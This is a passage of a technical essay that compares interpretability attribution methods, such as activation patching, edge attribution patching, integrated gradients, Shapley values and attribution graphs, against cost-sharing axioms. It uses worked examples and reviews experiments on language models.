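Activation patching is ablation with a baseline from a second prompt. In a common test, a model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave an apple to someone, and it has to name Mary. The researcher changes the names in a second prompt, records a component's activation there, inserts it into the run on the first prompt, and measures the change in output:

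φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point to an advantage in inserting a value that the component actually takes on some prompt, rather than zero.

The formula satisfies additivity, the dummy axiom and scale invariance. It also satisfies demand monotonicity, because raising a component affects only the first term. It fails completeness, as the ablation effects of 215 and 91 for (x₁ + x₂)³ showed. It also fails aggregation consistency, because those effects are 43 and 91 per unit.

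A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, starting from the second prompt and restoring one component at a time. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) defines importance this way. For (x₁ + x₂)³, restoring each component alone adds 125 and 1. Averaging the two directions gives 170 and 46, which are the Shapley-Shubik credits. This works only for two components. For a product of three components that each go from 0 to 1, removing any one lowers the output by 1 and restoring any one adds 0, so the averages sum to 1.5, although the output changes by only 1.

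Activation patching needs a separate run for each item that receives credit, and researchers often want to credit edges as well as components. An edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces all those runs with one gradient:

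φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x)

Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, which computes all the partial derivatives at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and called this edge attribution patching (EAP). The credit of an edge is the change in the first component's output times the gradient at the second component's input.

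Multiplying each component's activation by its gradient is marginal-cost pricing, which satisfies all the classical axioms except completeness. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, the credits are 540 and 108. Their ratio is right, but they add up to 648, which is three times the output of 216.

Syed and colleagues describe a worse failure. Some researchers measure behaviour by KL divergence, which is how far the model's predictions have moved from its original ones. On the original prompt the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Every component therefore gets zero credit, no matter how much patching it would change the predictions.

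Suppose a network has one hidden unit, H = x², and its output is H². When the input x goes from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1. H is the only component in its layer, so completeness requires a credit of 1. The gradient of the output with respect to H is 2H, so attribution patching gives H a credit of 2 if the researcher takes the gradient at x = 1, and a credit of 0 if the researcher takes it at x = 0.

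Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients from the two ends, which gives exactly 1 in the example. The average gives the Aumann-Shapley credits whenever the rest of the network is a quadratic function, because the gradient then changes at a constant rate along the line. It fails for steeper functions such as H³, where the credit would be 1.5 instead of 1.

Relevance patching also needs only one backward pass, but it replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves credit from one layer to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared it with EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps. The two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

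### Two methods called EAP-IG

EAP-IG stands for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues blend the embeddings of the two prompts, which are the lists of numbers that represent their tokens, and run the network on each blend. They average the gradient over these runs and multiply it by the component's total change in activation. If H(t) is the layer's activations when the blend is a fraction t of the way to the actual prompt, the credit is

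φᵢ = (Hᵢ − H′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂Hᵢ (H(t)) dt

Conductance follows the same activations as EAP-IG but multiplies the gradient by the component's speed at each moment, whereas EAP-IG averages the gradient first and then multiplies by the component's total movement. In the example, the gradient at time t is 2t², which averages 2/3, so EAP-IG attributes 2/3 to H. Conductance attributes 1, which is higher because H moves fastest when the gradient is largest. For a whole layer, EAP-IG's total falls short of conductance's by the covariance over time between each component's speed and its gradient, summed over the components.

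Mueller and colleagues call this version EAP-IG-inputs. The other version, EAP-IG-activations, moves a layer's activations in a straight line, regardless of how the input produced them. This is integrated gradients applied to that layer, and it gives H the full credit of 1.

In practice both versions average over a few steps. Hanna and colleagues use five, and their steps include the actual prompt but leave out the baseline. Applying that scheme to both versions gives the following credits for H:

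| Number of steps | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (attribution patching) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 1.00 |

With three steps, EAP-IG-inputs looks almost complete only because two errors cancel. Adding steps makes the total less accurate. An auditor checking completeness should therefore increase the number of steps until the credits stop changing.

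Hanna and colleagues describe another variant, from the AutoCircuit library, that moves every component in the network partway at the same time. At time t, the input is t and H is t × t² = t³, so the average gradient and the credit are both 1/2.

### Is EAP-IG complete?

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present the software library CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They recommend EAP-IG as its default method and write that it satisfies the completeness and sensitivity axioms of integrated gradients. Sensitivity requires that if only one component changes and the output changes too, that component gets some credit.

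The example already shows that EAP-IG-inputs violates completeness, and a small modification shows that it also violates sensitivity. If the output is H² − 2H/3, it rises by 1/3 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the average gradient with respect to H is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, so H gets zero credit. The credit can even have the wrong sign in a network with a single hidden unit. If the output is H² − 0.8H, it rises by 0.2, but H gets about −0.13.

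Seth and colleagues print a different formula, although they cite Hanna and colleagues for it. It interpolates the activation at the receiving component's input instead of the embeddings. That input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry, so the changes on those edges add up to the change in the input. The formula is therefore complete for the edges into one component, because their credits add up to the effect of patching the whole input when only that input changes. It is not complete for a layer. If the output is the product of two components' inputs and each input goes from 0 to 1, the edges into each component get 1, for a total of 2, although the output changes by only 1.

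Other recent papers use the embedding version. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses five steps to find the parts of a model to edit. Cheng and colleagues use ten, and also adapt the formula to steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations to make the model refuse or comply. They increase the steering strength from zero instead of blending prompts. The steered layer's activations then move in a straight line, so the credits are complete at that layer in the limit of many steps, but not necessarily in later layers.

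EAP-IG-inputs is complete in the limit when the components' activations move at a constant rate, as embeddings do, or when the rest of the network is linear and so has a constant gradient. In other cases, the credits add up correctly only by chance. For example, in the earlier two-unit network, EAP-IG-inputs gives credits of 1/4 and 3/4, which happen to add up to the output of 1.

EAP-IG-inputs fails completeness but still satisfies additivity, the dummy axiom and scale invariance, and it stays stable when a feature is split. This is because, within a layer, each component's credit is its change times an average gradient that does not depend on how a dictionary divides the activations. The credits do depend on earlier layers, which determine the path the activations take.

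Even under a complete method, the credits of all the edges in a network need not add up to the change in output. If H copies x and the output copies H, raising x by 1 raises the output by 1, but both edges get a credit of 1, for a total of 2. Completeness applies only to a set of edges that every route from input to output crosses exactly once.

### Integrated gradients on learned features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applies the activation version to learned features. The paper trains dictionaries for several places in each layer and treats each dictionary's error as one more component. Its formula uses ten gradients, taken at points from the baseline to nine tenths of the way to the actual activations, so it would give 0.9 in the H example.

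As printed, the formula adds up the ten gradients without dividing by ten, which makes every credit ten times too large but leaves the ranking unchanged. The formula in *MIB* has a smaller error. It adds up Z + 1 gradients but divides by Z, so with five steps a linear component would get 1.2 times its proper credit.

Whether the credits add up to the total change depends on where the dictionary is applied. Language models have a residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Everything that reaches the output passes through this stream, so the credits for the features and error there can add up to the whole change. If the dictionary covers only one layer's contribution to the stream, information also reaches the output through the rest of the stream, and the credits add up only to the effect of patching that contribution.

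Marks and colleagues present their formula as an estimate of the effect of patching a single feature. That aim conflicts with completeness. Suppose the output is the product of two features that both go from 0 to 1. Moving one feature while the other stays at 1 gives it a credit of 1, which is exactly its patching effect, but the two credits then add up to 2 when the output changes by only 1. Moving both together gives each a credit of 1/2, so the credits add up to the change in output, but each is half the patching effect. Code that moves all the features in a layer at once to save time computes these credits of 1/2.

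### Shapley values for neurons, experts and channels

Other researchers keep the Shapley value and reduce the number of players. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) removes combinations of units and credits each unit with its average effect. One model it tests is Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers that each contain eight experts (subnetworks that handle different tokens). The 256 experts are the players, and the value of a group is the model's accuracy when the other experts are removed.

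This method divides the total once among the experts in all 32 layers, whereas integrated gradients divides the whole change again in every layer. The credits add up to the full model's accuracy minus its accuracy with no experts. Each expert that is present computes its output from what the remaining experts before it produce, so its activation can differ from its value in the full model.

Dixit and colleagues also compute a separate Shapley value for each pixel of a generated image. This relies on additivity, which means that a unit's credits for the individual pixels add up to its credit for the image's total brightness.

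With few enough players, no sampling is necessary. An attention head uses queries and keys to decide which positions to read from, and values to decide what to copy. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat these three channels as players. They run the head with every combination of channels from the two prompts, which makes eight runs. If S with subscripts denotes the head's score when the listed channels come from the actual prompt, the query channel gets

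φ_Q = (S_Q − S_∅)/3 + (S_QK − S_K)/6 + (S_QV − S_V)/6 + (S_QKV − S_KV)/3

The three credits add up to S_QKV − S_∅. But the score measures how well the head's output aligns with a direction that separates two answers, so completeness here applies only to that alignment, not to the model's output. Saurez and colleagues then pass importance back to earlier components with an algorithm that, as printed, multiplies by the later head's importance twice, so completeness does not extend across the network.

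### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace parts of a language model with learned features that imitate them, and then draw a graph of how the features affect one another on a single prompt. They hold the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values that the prompt produces. With those parts frozen and the set of active features fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier activations. The credit of source s for target r is

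φ(s→r) = aₛ × w(s→r)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the weight of its direct effect on the target. *circuit-tracer*, a library for the method, computes these effects for every active feature, input token and error term.

Since the frozen network is linear, every path gives the same credits and every axiom holds. That includes demand monotonicity and the average-cost axiom, which Friedman and Moulin proved incompatible in general. They are compatible here because a linear function has no interactions to divide.

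The credits can still be wrong for the original network. Suppose a feature x is added to a constant of 1, and a normalisation step divides the sum by its own size. The output is (x + 1)/(x + 1), which is always 1. At x = 1 the frozen divisor is 2, so x gets a credit of 1/2 even though it never affects the output. This violates the dummy axiom and also completeness, because the true change in output is zero.

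Freezing attention weights can hide their effect on the output. If the output is an attention weight times a value, and both go from 0 to 1, the value gets all the credit, as it would on a path where the attention weight changes first. So if one feature acts through attention and another through a value, they can get different credit per unit even when the output depends only on their sum.

Fixing the set of active features causes a separate problem. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies it in dictionaries that keep only the k highest-scoring features. If k is 1 and two features score 1.0 and 0.9, lowering the first score to 0.7 switches the first feature off and the second on at 0.9. The usual graph predicts only that the first falls by 0.3. In Li's tests on five public pairs of dictionaries, removing one feature changed which features the next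 layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then repeats the selection. Its results are no longer additive across interventions. For example, when two interventions each lower the first score by 0.06, neither changes the selection alone, but applying both does.

### Absolute values and averages over prompts

Most users want a short list of important components, so they discard the signs of the credits when combining them. Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge's credit and average it over pairs of prompts. If two edges have credits of +3 and −2, the output changes by 1, but the absolute values add up to 5. Dividing an edge into parts with opposite effects would raise that total further.

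Apollo Research's root mean square has a similar effect across prompts. The table shows three components over 100 prompts:

| Credits over 100 prompts | Mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 on every prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 on half, −1 on half | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +10 on one prompt, 0 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Only the plain mean is complete, since 0.6 is the average change in output. But it gives no credit to the second component, which matters on every prompt. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute value because some attention heads lower a model's performance on the task with Mary and John but are still part of how the model does it. Zhao and colleagues also want to find the edges that matter in either direction. Mueller and colleagues use signed credits to find components that help, and absolute values to reproduce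 the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

An auditor can avoid the choice by reporting positive and negative credits separately. For the two edges, these are +3 and −2, which show both effects and still add up to the change in output.

Marks and colleagues preserve the signed total by adding a feature's credits over token positions and then averaging over prompts. Li and Subramani discard even the size of the credits. They list the top components for each prompt and keep those that make the list for at least a chosen share of prompts, usually half. This would drop the third component in the table, although it could be responsible for a rare harmful reply.

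### What the calculations cost

For one pair of prompts and all the edges of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 32,493 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, 5 steps | 6 | 5 |
| EAP-IG-activations, 5 steps in each layer | 62 | 60 |
| Shapley value, 100 random orders | 3.2 million | 0 |

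The activation version takes more computation because a researcher has to repeat the steps for every layer. Dictionaries at several places in each layer add more. Marks and colleagues use 19 dictionaries in a six-layer model, so their ten steps require up to 190 gradient computations. For Mixtral's 256 experts, 100 random orders would take about 25,500 runs per prompt.

An attribution graph needs one derivative calculation for each active feature. The dictionaries Li studies for one small model keep 16 features active per token, so the number of calculations is modest. Even so, Li found that rerunning the model was faster than computing the margin graph for the numbers of interventions tested.

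Averaging over a sample of complete random orders satisfies completeness exactly, because the changes in output within each order add up to the total change. It also satisfies the dummy axiom exactly. Additivity and demand monotonicity hold exactly if the researcher uses the same orders for the functions or inputs being compared, but only in expectation if the researcher draws new orders each time.

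Estimating credits from random orders gives interchangeable components equal credit only in expectation. For x₁x₂, with inputs changing from (0, 0) to (1, 1), 100 random orders give each component a credit with a standard deviation of 0.05 around the correct value of 1/2. If a program draws separate groups for each component instead of complete orders, completeness also holds only in expectation.

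Integrated gradients computed at random points on the line satisfies completeness only in expectation, but it exactly satisfies additivity, the dummy axiom and aggregation consistency if every component uses the same points.

### The methods against the axioms

The table's entries hold when credits are signed, integrals and averages are exact, and the components together carry everything from one layer to the output. Attribution patching uses the gradient at the actual activations. All the gradient methods fail demand monotonicity on x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) when the activations move in a straight line from zero. The gradient is constant along that line, so these methods give the same credits as the Aumann-Shapley rule, and a component's credit can fall as its activation grows.

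| Method | Completeness | Additivity | Dummy axiom | Scale invariance | Aggregation consistency | Demand monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, activation patching | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attribution patching, EAP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EAP-IG-inputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EAP-IG-activations, including learned features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
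| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attribution graph, for the frozen network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution graph, for the original network | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

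## Do credits that satisfy the axioms predict what a component does?

Credits that satisfy the axioms do not, in general, predict what a component does. Two networks can give their components identical credits under a method that satisfies completeness, additivity and the dummy axiom, and still respond in opposite ways when someone changes a component. Credits do predict the response when the part of the network after the component is close to linear, but only experiments can show whether trained language models are close enough. Experiments so far have found that credits often identify components that matter, but have not shown that methods satisfying more axioms identify better ones.

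### Identical credits, opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats reading credits as a statistical test. An auditor uses the credits to answer a yes-or-no question about the network, such as whether the output rises when a component rises. The test's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering yes, over all networks for which yes is correct. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering no, over all networks for which no is correct. Someone who ignores the credits and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The paper proves that if a method is complete and linear, no test based on its credits can have a sum above 1.

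"Linear" here means only that if the function is a sum of one-component functions, the method has to treat each of them separately. Together with completeness, this determines the credits for such a sum. Each component gets the value of its own function minus that function's value at the baseline, or minus its average value over the baselines if there are many. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both assign these credits.

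The theorem assumes that some of the baseline values lie outside the range the question is about, and that the class of networks contains functions that behave differently inside that range than outside it.

The proof idea is easy to see with one component that has a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. Suppose an auditor wants to know what happens as the component goes from 1.5 to 2.5. Each row of the table describes a function made of two straight pieces, which a small ReLU network can compute:

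| Output at 0 | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 2.5 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The output rises in the first row, stays flat in the second and falls in the third, but the credit is always 1. We can produce any combination of credits and slopes by adding functions like these, one for each component. A test based only on the credits gives the same result for all networks with the same credits, so any gain in sensitivity brings an equal loss in specificity.

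The first assumption fails for ablation, because ablating a component moves it to the baseline itself. In every row of the table, setting the component to zero lowers the output by 1, exactly as its credit predicts. But interactions between components cause the same kind of trouble for ablation. Here are three functions of two components that both go from 0 to 1:

| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Credits | Output lost by ablating either component |
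|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₁x₂ | 2 | 1 and 1 | −1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 4x₁x₂ − x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 1 and 1 | 3 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same credits in all three rows. In the first row, ablating a component with a positive credit raises the output.

The three functions differ only by multiples of x₁x₂ − x₁/2 − x₂/2, the earlier example of a function with zero credits. Similar functions exist for other paths. If a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, and gives x₁x₂ the credits q and 1 − q, then both components of x₁x₂ − qx₁ − (1 − q)x₂ get zero credit. Ablating component 1 lowers this function by 1 − q and ablating component 2 lowers it by q, so at least one ablation changes the output even though both credits are zero.

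The second assumption, a rich class of networks, is harder to judge. ReLU networks as a class are rich enough, but an auditor has one trained network, and the theorem shows only that misleading networks exist, not that training tends to produce them. Some are produced on purpose, however. Taimeskhanov and Garreau mention that earlier researchers had fine-tuned a model to make its saliency maps (scores for the pixels of an image) unreliable. An auditor who suspects that a developer or a training process has optimised against the credits should take the worst case seriously.

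At the other extreme, if the rest of the network is linear, each credit equals the ablation effect and also gives the correct slope. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove an approximate version for methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom and whose credits change little when the function's values change little. The credits of any such method are close to the gradient times the change in activation, provided that the function's second derivatives are small. Integrated gradients does not meet the continuity condition, but we can derive a bound for it directly:

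|credit of i − ablation effect of i| ≤ M × |Δᵢ| × ( ‖Δ‖ + |Δᵢ| ) / 2

Here Δᵢ is component i's distance from its baseline, ‖Δ‖ is the length of the whole layer's change, and M is the largest size the matrix of second derivatives reaches between the baseline and the actual activations. The bound comes from comparing both quantities with the gradient at the actual activations. Integrated gradients moves the whole layer, so its average gradient can differ from that gradient by up to M‖Δ‖/2. Ablation moves only component i, so its average gradient can differ by up to M|Δᵢ|/2.

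This guarantee is weak for a wide layer. If 1,000 components all move by the same distance, ‖Δ‖ is about 32 times |Δᵢ|. The effect of a small change to one component may then be nearly linear even though the effect of changing the whole layer is not.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the question in the first table, two runs are enough, one with the component at 1.5 and one with it at 2.5. But trying 20 values for each of the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take about 650,000 runs per prompt. An auditor might use credits to choose which components to test, but would then miss any component whose credit is near zero because its effects cancel out.

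### Small changes and large ones

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found a related conflict in piecewise linear networks. On each piece, the output is w · x + b, where w lists the slopes and b is a constant. They want any two inputs on the same piece to get the same scores, a property they call weak dependence. The gradient has this property because it equals w everywhere on the piece.

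They also want completeness, in the loose sense that one can recover the output from the scores and the input. With D inputs, a piece has D slopes and a constant, or D + 1 numbers, and D scores cannot hold them all. (This argument needs the scores to vary continuously with the slopes and the constant. Otherwise, one score could encode two numbers by interleaving their digits.)

Their example has two pieces. The output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1. As they define it, the function jumps to zero elsewhere, which a ReLU network cannot do. But the following network agrees with it on both pieces and is continuous:

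x₁ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1)

With a baseline of zero, the credits are:

| Values of x₁ and x₂ | Integrated gradients | Gradient times value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 2 |
| 4 and 4 | 10 and 6 | 12 and 4 |

All three points lie on the piece where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but integrated gradients ranks x₂ first at one point and ties the two at another. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counterintuitive, but integrated gradients is exactly right for an auditor who plans to ablate something. In the continuous version, setting x₁ to zero at (1.5, 1.5) lowers the output by 2.5, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3.5. Gradient times value correctly predicts the effect of small changes but not of removal.

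Both columns of the table add up to the output, so the table does not show the conflict with completeness. Gradient times value is complete on these two pieces because their constants are zero. At (2, 0.5), the continuous network is on a different piece, where its output is 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. Gradient times value gives credits of 6 and 1.5 there, and their sum of 7.5 is 2 more than the output of 5.5.

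Srinivas and Fleuret assign the missing amount to the network's biases. For any ReLU network, the output equals the gradient times the input plus the gradient with respect to each bias times that bias. These "full gradients" are complete and depend only on the piece, but they can differ from the effect of removing an input. In the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, x gets no credit and a bias gets the entire output of 1, although setting x to zero would reduce the output to zero.

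The method did well in tests that removed pixels from images, but the tested version takes absolute values and rescales the scores before adding them up. That version is no longer complete, so its success isn't evidence for completeness.

### When retraining reverses the ranking

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents an impossibility result about rankings rather than individual credits. It considers strongly correlated inputs, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a lender's data. A model can rely on either one and predict almost equally well, so one training run might produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another a model that relies mainly on debt-to-income ratio.

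A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, while a stable ranking is the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs tied, and then it is not complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking decides between every two inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't count against completeness in the cost sharing sense, which requires credits to add up to the output. Integrated gradients satisfies both this completeness and linearity, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that the two cannot coexist, although Caraker and colleagues say it does when reviewing earlier work.

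Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They recommend averaging the credits over at least 25 retrained models, which brought the rate of reversals below 1% and left interchangeable inputs tied.

That remedy suits someone who wants to know which inputs carry information about the outcome, but not someone who has to approve a particular network, because the average describes what training tends to produce. If the lender deploys the model that relies on income, the auditor needs to know that.

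Requiring stability may not make sense for internal components, since neuron 500 in one training run has no particular counterpart in another. The theorem is more relevant to dictionaries of learned features, which researchers train separately from the network. If two patterns nearly always occur together in the text, different training runs may divide them into features differently, and the features may then rank differently. As explained earlier, integrated gradients keeps the total credit for a given part of the activations stable, but not the ranking of the individual features.

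### Should credits add up at all?

Researchers disagree about whether completeness is worth having. In an online discussion of integrated gradients, one critic tentatively argued that no sensible attribution method can achieve it, and neither can any sensible way of dividing responsibility in general. A defender replied, also tentatively, that scores with no fixed total hardly count as attributions.

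For the product x₁x₂, each component's credit is only half of its ablation effect, which is the critic's clearest example. The defender's is redundancy, where either component is enough by itself. Removing one changes nothing, so both ablation effects are zero, and an auditor who looked only at ablation effects would find nothing responsible for the behaviour. A complete method has to credit something. Completeness also makes it meaningful to say that ten features account for 80% of a change, as long as the credits have the same sign.

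But completeness is a weak requirement by itself. Anyone can make a list of scores complete by multiplying them by the same number. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at 5 and 1, this changes the ablation effects from 215 and 91 to 152 and 64, which add up to 216. The rescaled scores are no better for prediction than the original ones, and they violate additivity because the multiplier depends on the function. Completeness seriously constrains a method only when combined with additivity and the dummy axiom, and the impossibility results apply to these combinations.

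Taimeskhanov and Garreau, who keep only linearity among these axioms, start with indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, because it seems easier to say what a good explanation would be for such a simple function. Suppose there are two components with values between 0 and 1. In their first example, a component gets credit for a box if its value lies within the box's range for that component. The credit equals the length of the box in the other direction, since a long box puts little restriction on the other component. Any continuous function is approximately a sum of many small boxes with different heights, so linearity extends the credits to all continuous functions:

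φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy

Each component's credit is the average output when that component keeps its actual value and the other component takes every value from 0 to 1. Statisticians already use these averages and call them partial dependence.

The result is a problem for an auditor because it can credit a component that has no effect. If the output is just x₁, component 2 still gets a credit of 1/2 at every input. Subtracting the function's average over all inputs removes this credit and leaves component 1 with x₁ − 1/2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's framework allows many other weightings of the boxes, but the user has to choose one, and what the credits mean depends on that choice.

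### What happens when researchers remove the components

Most experiments on component credits remove the highest-ranked components and measure how much worse the model performs. Early versions came from pruning, in which engineers delete parts of a network to make it smaller. In a related 2018 test by Dhamdhere and colleagues, small image classifiers used only selected filters, and conductance did better than two measures that do not satisfy completeness.

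Dixit and colleagues tested Shapley values by pruning networks with 200 hidden neurons that they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. They regularised some of the networks by penalising large weights during training. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance in the regularised networks and to 50% in the others. Removing the 160 with the lowest values instead had no effect on the regularised networks and a slight effect on the others.

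They also ranked the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B by their contributions to addition, subtraction and multiplication, then tested the ranking on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The full model solved about 65% of them.

| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked one | Slight rise |
| The 5 lowest | Fall of 4% on average |
| The 70 lowest | Fall of 14% |
| A single high-ranked one | About the same fall as for the 70 lowest |
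| The 40 highest | Fall to zero |

This is good evidence that Shapley values find experts that matter, especially because the test used different problems from those used for the ranking. Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy on the original tasks by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference.

Dixit and colleagues compare Shapley values only with the size of a neuron's weights, which engineers often use as a guide to importance, so the experiment does not show that Shapley values find such experts better than other attribution methods would. In digit networks with up to 50 hidden neurons and no regularisation, weight size had almost no correlation with the Shapley value.

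A component can also matter for reasons mostly unrelated to the behaviour under study. Li and Subramani tested for this in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with Mary and John, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each task, they listed the top 10% of components on each of 1,000 prompts and defined the circuit as the components on at least half of these lists. They then set all the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

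They did this with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, at two levels of detail. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the groups of neurons that follow the heads in each layer) at the coarse level, and single neurons at the fine level.

| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's list that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
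| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and blocks varied little between prompts, and removing them usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. But removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but included few of the neurons that ranked highest on individual prompts. Learned features in one of the Gemma models behaved much like neurons.

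There were exceptions in both directions. Removing the components that appeared in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for the task with Mary and John left accuracy on that task unchanged, so in that case high credits did not predict any damage.

One reason for the overlap may be that the coarse components differ so much in size. In the Llama model, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma models, they make up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Under EAP-IG, a block's credit is the sum of its activations' credits, so a block with many activations tends to get a large credit unless those credits cancel. Li and Subramani instead suggest that these blocks do general-purpose work that every task needs, and both explanations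 may be true.

The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For heads and blocks, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Two random selections of a tenth of the components would overlap by about 0.05, so the two methods agree more than they would by chance, but auditors using different methods would investigate mostly different components.

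### A method with few of the axioms

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, that does not divide up the output and needs no baseline or second prompt. It takes 100 examples of a task, each rewritten in five ways, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, averaging over the five versions to reduce noise from the wording. It then finds the few directions that explain 95% of the gradients' total squared size in each layer, separately for attention and MLP weights. A head scores highly if its weights have a large part in those directions and the gradients for its layer point in similar directions across examples.

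These scores do not add up to a change in output. They are also not additive, because the main directions of the sum of two sets of gradients are not the sums of each set's main directions. The scores also depend on how the network is written. Doubling a head's value weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but it halves the gradients for the value weights and doubles those for the output weights. The method does satisfy a version of the dummy axiom, because weights that never affect the loss have zero gradients and so score zero.

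Zhang and colleagues compared the method with attribution patching and two versions of EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They measured a recovery score that is 1 when no heads are patched and 0 when all are. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly. In all six tasks they plot, the new method's curve was close to those of the older methods or better. In four, it beat every older method within the first ten heads.

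For the task with Mary and John, researchers had already identified a circuit of 26 heads. The ten heads ranked highest by the new method all belonged to that circuit, as did the ten ranked highest by EAP-IG. A random choice of ten heads would include about two from the circuit.

A method does not score well just because it uses gradients. Ranking heads by gradient size did worse on every task, and ranking them by how consistently their gradients pointed in one direction was often no better than chance.

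The same study found nine components, mostly in the earliest layers, that contributed to all twelve of its tasks, which fits Li and Subramani's finding that tasks share components. It also found narrower groups, such as two heads in later layers that helped with two number-comparison tasks and almost nothing else. This suggests that the coarse circuits in Li and Subramani's study lack specificity partly because components that every task depends on dominate the top 10%.

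### Do more axioms help?

The comparisons between methods point in different directions:

| Comparison | Difference in axioms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance and two simpler measures, on image filters | Only conductance is complete | Conductance better |
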